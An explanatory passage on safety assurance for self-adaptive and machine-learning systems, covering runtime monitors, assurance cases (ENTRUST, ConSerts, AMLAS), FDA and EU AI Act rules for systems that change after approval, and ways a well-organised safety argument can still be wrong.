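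A system can also be unsafe without triggering an alarm. A monitor receives data only from the states that the system visits. In the earlier example of a job backlog, the certificate was invalid only when the backlog was zero, so a run that never reached zero would not reveal the flaw. Even a valid certificate allows some accidents. If it guarantees safety with a probability of 94%, up to 6% of runs may become unsafe without contradicting it, so those runs alone don't justify an alarm.

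Engineers can allow for the detection delay if they know how quickly an assumption can fail. Suppose wear reduces a car's braking rate by at most 0.1 m/s² a month, and the monitor needs up to ten months to detect a loss of 1 m/s². If the measured rate is 5 m/s², the decision module should assume 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, with the acceleration and delay used earlier, the car must switch to its fallback 59.1 metres from an obstacle instead of 48.5. This margin covers worn brakes but not ice, which can reduce the braking rate within a second. The car would have to detect ice before reaching it, or always keep enough distance to stop on it.

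## How is the evidence combined into a case for safety?

A self-driving car might have a verified fallback, a tested pedestrian detector and a monitor for its brakes. Each supports a limited claim, and whoever approves the car has to decide whether the claims together show that it is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

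Traditional certification relies on detailed standards, such as DO-178B for aircraft software. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, observes that this works in conservative fields, where standards can incorporate lessons from earlier systems. It is likely to work less well where innovation outpaces experience, as with systems that change their behaviour while they run.

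### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case breaks its main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often diagram the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format that shows the claims, the reasoning that connects them, the evidence and the assumptions.

Suppose a learner in DeltaIoT picks 25 of the 4,096 routings for the model checker to verify. The main claim of the safety case is that the network's expected packet loss is at most 10% in every cycle.

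| Claim | Evidence | Available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The managing system applies only routings that passed the check, or else the failsafe setting | Proof about the MAPE-K loop | Before deployment |
| The failsafe setting loses at most 10% of packets | Tests in the worst expected conditions | Before deployment |
| The routing chosen in this cycle loses at most 10% in the runtime model | An estimate of 9% or less, with a margin of one percentage point | Every cycle |
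| The runtime model matches the network | Recent packet counts for each link | Every cycle |
| The learner usually keeps an acceptable routing | Tests, then regular audits of the full adaptation space | Before and during operation |

The main claim depends only on the first four rows, because the failsafe setting covers the case where the learner drops every acceptable routing. A pedestrian detector has no such checker, so its error rate would have to be part of the main argument.

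### ENTRUST: an argument with placeholders

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2018), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, present ENTRUST, a method for building a managing system and its assurance case together. It has seven stages:

1. Engineers model the MAPE-K loop as timed automata, as in ActivFORMS, starting from reusable templates. They also build a probabilistic model of the managed system, leaving unknown values open.
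2. The model checker UPPAAL verifies nine properties that apply to every ENTRUST system, and the rule for entering a failsafe setting.
3. Engineers fill in part of a standard argument for self-adaptive systems. Placeholders remain for results that depend on conditions during operation.
4. They load the verified automata into a virtual machine and connect it to the system's sensors and controls.
5. They deploy the system, preferably in its failsafe setting.
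6. When conditions change, the loop updates the probabilistic model, uses PRISM to find the best valid adaptation option, and applies it.
7. The software puts the new configuration and PRISM's results into the placeholders and stores this version of the assurance case.

The two case studies use versions of the underwater vehicle and the currency trading service from the EvoChecker tests.

| | Underwater vehicle | Trading service |
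| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptation options | 147 | 64 |
| Requirements checked during operation | At least 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres | At least 90% of workflows succeed, with an average response time of at most 5 seconds |
| Failsafe if no valid option is found within 2 seconds | Stop the vehicle | Place no orders |
| Time to analyse all options | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

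In one scenario, the vehicle was using its second and third sensors at 2.8 m/s when the third sensor's rate fell from four measurements a second to one. Without adaptation, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. ENTRUST switched to the first and second sensors at 3.2 m/s and entered the new result, 21 measurements, in the placeholder for the measurement requirement. The proof of the failsafe rule stayed the same because it holds for every configuration.

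In the trading service, a market data provider recovered from a fault. ENTRUST switched back to it, chose a cheaper alarm service, and recorded a reliability of 0.926, above the required 0.9.

ENTRUST chose the right configuration after every simulated change in these scenarios. But Calinescu and colleagues say the method still needs evidence from real-world use before anyone approaches a regulator. Analysis time also grows exponentially with the size of the system, which limits this version to a few hundred options.

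The vehicle's 21 measurements exceed the requirement by only one. If the model overestimates the sensors' accuracy by slightly more than 5%, the true figure is below 20 and the claim in the assurance case is false. ENTRUST's standard argument covers the model's accuracy under a general claim about good software engineering, which engineers have to support separately. The argument has no placeholder for current evidence that the model matches conditions at sea. An engineer could add one and fill it with evidence from a runtime monitor.

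### Other ways to keep an argument current

*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) describes assurance as a process that lasts for the system's whole life, in which people and the system jointly produce new evidence. It sets out ten requirements for this process. For example, the system must finish updating the argument before it does anything the old argument did not cover, and people must be able to audit the result.

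The tools that produce the evidence must also be shown to be reliable. A model checker that runs during operation, for instance, would need certification for that use. ENTRUST meets this requirement only in part, since its case for UPPAAL and PRISM rests on testing and the tools' long record of successful use.

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are for systems whose parts come from different manufacturers. *Overture*, an introduction from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute that develops ConSerts, explains how engineers derive one from an assurance case. The ConSert includes a demand wherever the argument depends on another system, and a requirement for runtime evidence wherever it depends on something that only a sensor or a person on site can confirm. Logical "and" and "or" gates combine these conditions to determine which safety guarantees follow.

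Suppose a robot arm may move at 1 m/s if a scanner guarantees to report any person within 100 milliseconds, and otherwise only at 0.25 m/s. When a factory connects the two machines, the software compares the arm's demand with the scanner's guarantee, so a guarantee of 80 milliseconds allows the higher speed but one of 150 does not. If the lens gets dirty during operation, the scanner withdraws its guarantee and the arm slows to 0.25 m/s.

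The software filters out brief glitches by taking a majority vote over recent readings. With three readings taken 100 milliseconds apart, it may take 200 milliseconds to detect that the guarantee no longer holds, and the arm moves 20 centimetres in that time. The safety analysis has to include this delay.

ENTRUST calculates new evidence after a change, whereas a ConSert only selects among guarantees that engineers justified in advance. This makes a ConSert quick to evaluate, even on a small processor. But the evaluation doesn't check whether the scanner's guarantee is true. If the scanner uses a learned detector, the scanner's manufacturer has to support the guarantee with a separate assurance case.

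*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to software updates. Its framework covers design, operation and later changes. After an update, the framework would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and plan new evidence according to cost and importance. So far the researchers have built only the design part, which they demonstrate with a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a plugin runs PRISM and regenerates the corresponding argument. The researchers leave monitoring during operation and learning components for future work.

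### Arguing for a learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process for arguing that a pedestrian detector is good enough, which none of the methods above does. AMLAS was developed at the University of York and has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, deriving its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Engineers work through the stages alongside development and fit the results into ready-made argument patterns.

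*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that recognises pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. AMLAS therefore doesn't need an exact definition of a pedestrian. For example, engineers might work out from a car's stopping distance that its detector must find 95% of pedestrians within 50 metres, in rain as well as in sunshine. They then have to show why missing the other 5% is acceptable, perhaps because the car also has radar.

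The guidance covers supervised learning before deployment, so it doesn't directly apply to a component that keeps learning in operation. If engineers instead release retrained copies, the component's role and requirements may stay the same, but the engineers need to renew the evidence about data, training and verification each time.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to update an approved product. In the United States, Congress changed the law on medical devices in December 2022 so that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. In its guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three things:

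- a description of the planned changes,
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with criteria for accepting it, and
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

For example, the plan for a device that detects irregular heartbeats might allow retraining on data from new hospitals as long as the device still finds at least 95% of cases. The manufacturer could release a retrained version that finds 96%, but would need a new application for a version that also diagnoses another disease.

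The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk AI system needs a conformity assessment, which establishes that it meets the Act's requirements, and another after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, Article 43 does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and included in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

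These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The FDA's rules and the AI Act both accept changes within limits declared beforehand, much as ASTM F3269 lets manufacturers update an aircraft's complex function while trusted components safeguard it. The FDA reviews the plan that sets these limits, whereas the AI Act lets providers carry out the assessment themselves for many of the listed uses.

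Declared limits are only as reliable as the test that enforces them. Suppose retrained versions of the heartbeat device really find 94% of cases, just below the limit, and the manufacturer tests each version on 500 new patients with the condition. Each version has about a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests five versions, there is about a 67% chance that at least one passes. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires a safety margin.

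### Can a convincing argument be wrong?

An engineer arguing that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. The resulting case may be well organised and still contain a claim that its evidence doesn't support.

The nuclear robot provides an example. One property in Abeywickrama and colleagues' list is described as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. The formula beside it is

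P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

where F means "at some time", rad = 1 means warning-level radiation and sw = 1 means cautious mode. It requires only that the two coincide at least once in a run. A robot that reacted to one warning and ignored the next ten would satisfy it. A separate check, made with another tool, does link every radiation reading to the right speed, so the robot's design may well be sound. But an argument that used PRISM's result as evidence for the word "always" would be wrong, and rerunning PRISM would never reveal the mistake.

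Automatic regeneration can also hide a change for the worse. The list includes 11 navigation properties, such as the probability of entering a forbidden zone. PRISM computes a number for each, but none of them sets a limit. If a new version of the robot doubled that probability, the plugin could generate an equally tidy argument with the worse number. If each claim included a limit, such as "at most 1%", the result would be a pass or a failure.

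Defenders of assurance cases can reply that a written argument at least exposes such mistakes, because an auditor can compare the formula with the sentence next to it. ENTRUST stores every version of the argument for this purpose and lets operators approve major changes before they take effect. Abeywickrama and colleagues would manually review only claims with serious consequences and automate the review of the rest.

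These replies work only if people have time to review. DeltaIoT adapts up to 152 times a day, and nobody will read an assurance case for each adaptation. People can realistically judge the standard argument, the limits in it and the conditions under which software may fill it in. The regulators' approach to planned changes depends on the same division of work.

### Evidence produced with foundation models

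*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, proposes using large pretrained models to write much of the material for an assurance case. It cites TARGET, a tool in which a language model translates traffic rules into a simple formal language. Conventional software then checks the translation and turns it into driving tests. Another tool, SAFE, reconstructs crashes from accident reports.

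As with result checkers, the model only generates proposals, and an independent tool, such as a proof assistant, accepts or rejects them. But a generated formula can be well formed and still leave out an important exception, so a person has to compare it with the original requirement.

The agenda also warns that calibrated thresholds are not formal guarantees. Suppose a car switches to its fallback when a detector's uncertainty exceeds 0.3, because all 200 test drives below that value were safe. Under the same conditions as the tests, up to 1.5% of such drives could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence. A proof that the car always switches above 0.3 would not reduce that figure. If the car moves to a snowier region, the proof remains valid, but the 200 drives no longer support the 0.3 threshold.

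For this reason, the agenda advises against merging proofs, test results and field data into a single confidence score. Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework would give each claim a score and reopen the claim when its score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Even if those scores were accurate probabilities, a main claim that depends on four claims scored at 0.95 would be guaranteed only an 80% probability, because the four 5% chances of error can add up. An engineer also couldn't tell from a single score whether to repair a proof or collect more data.
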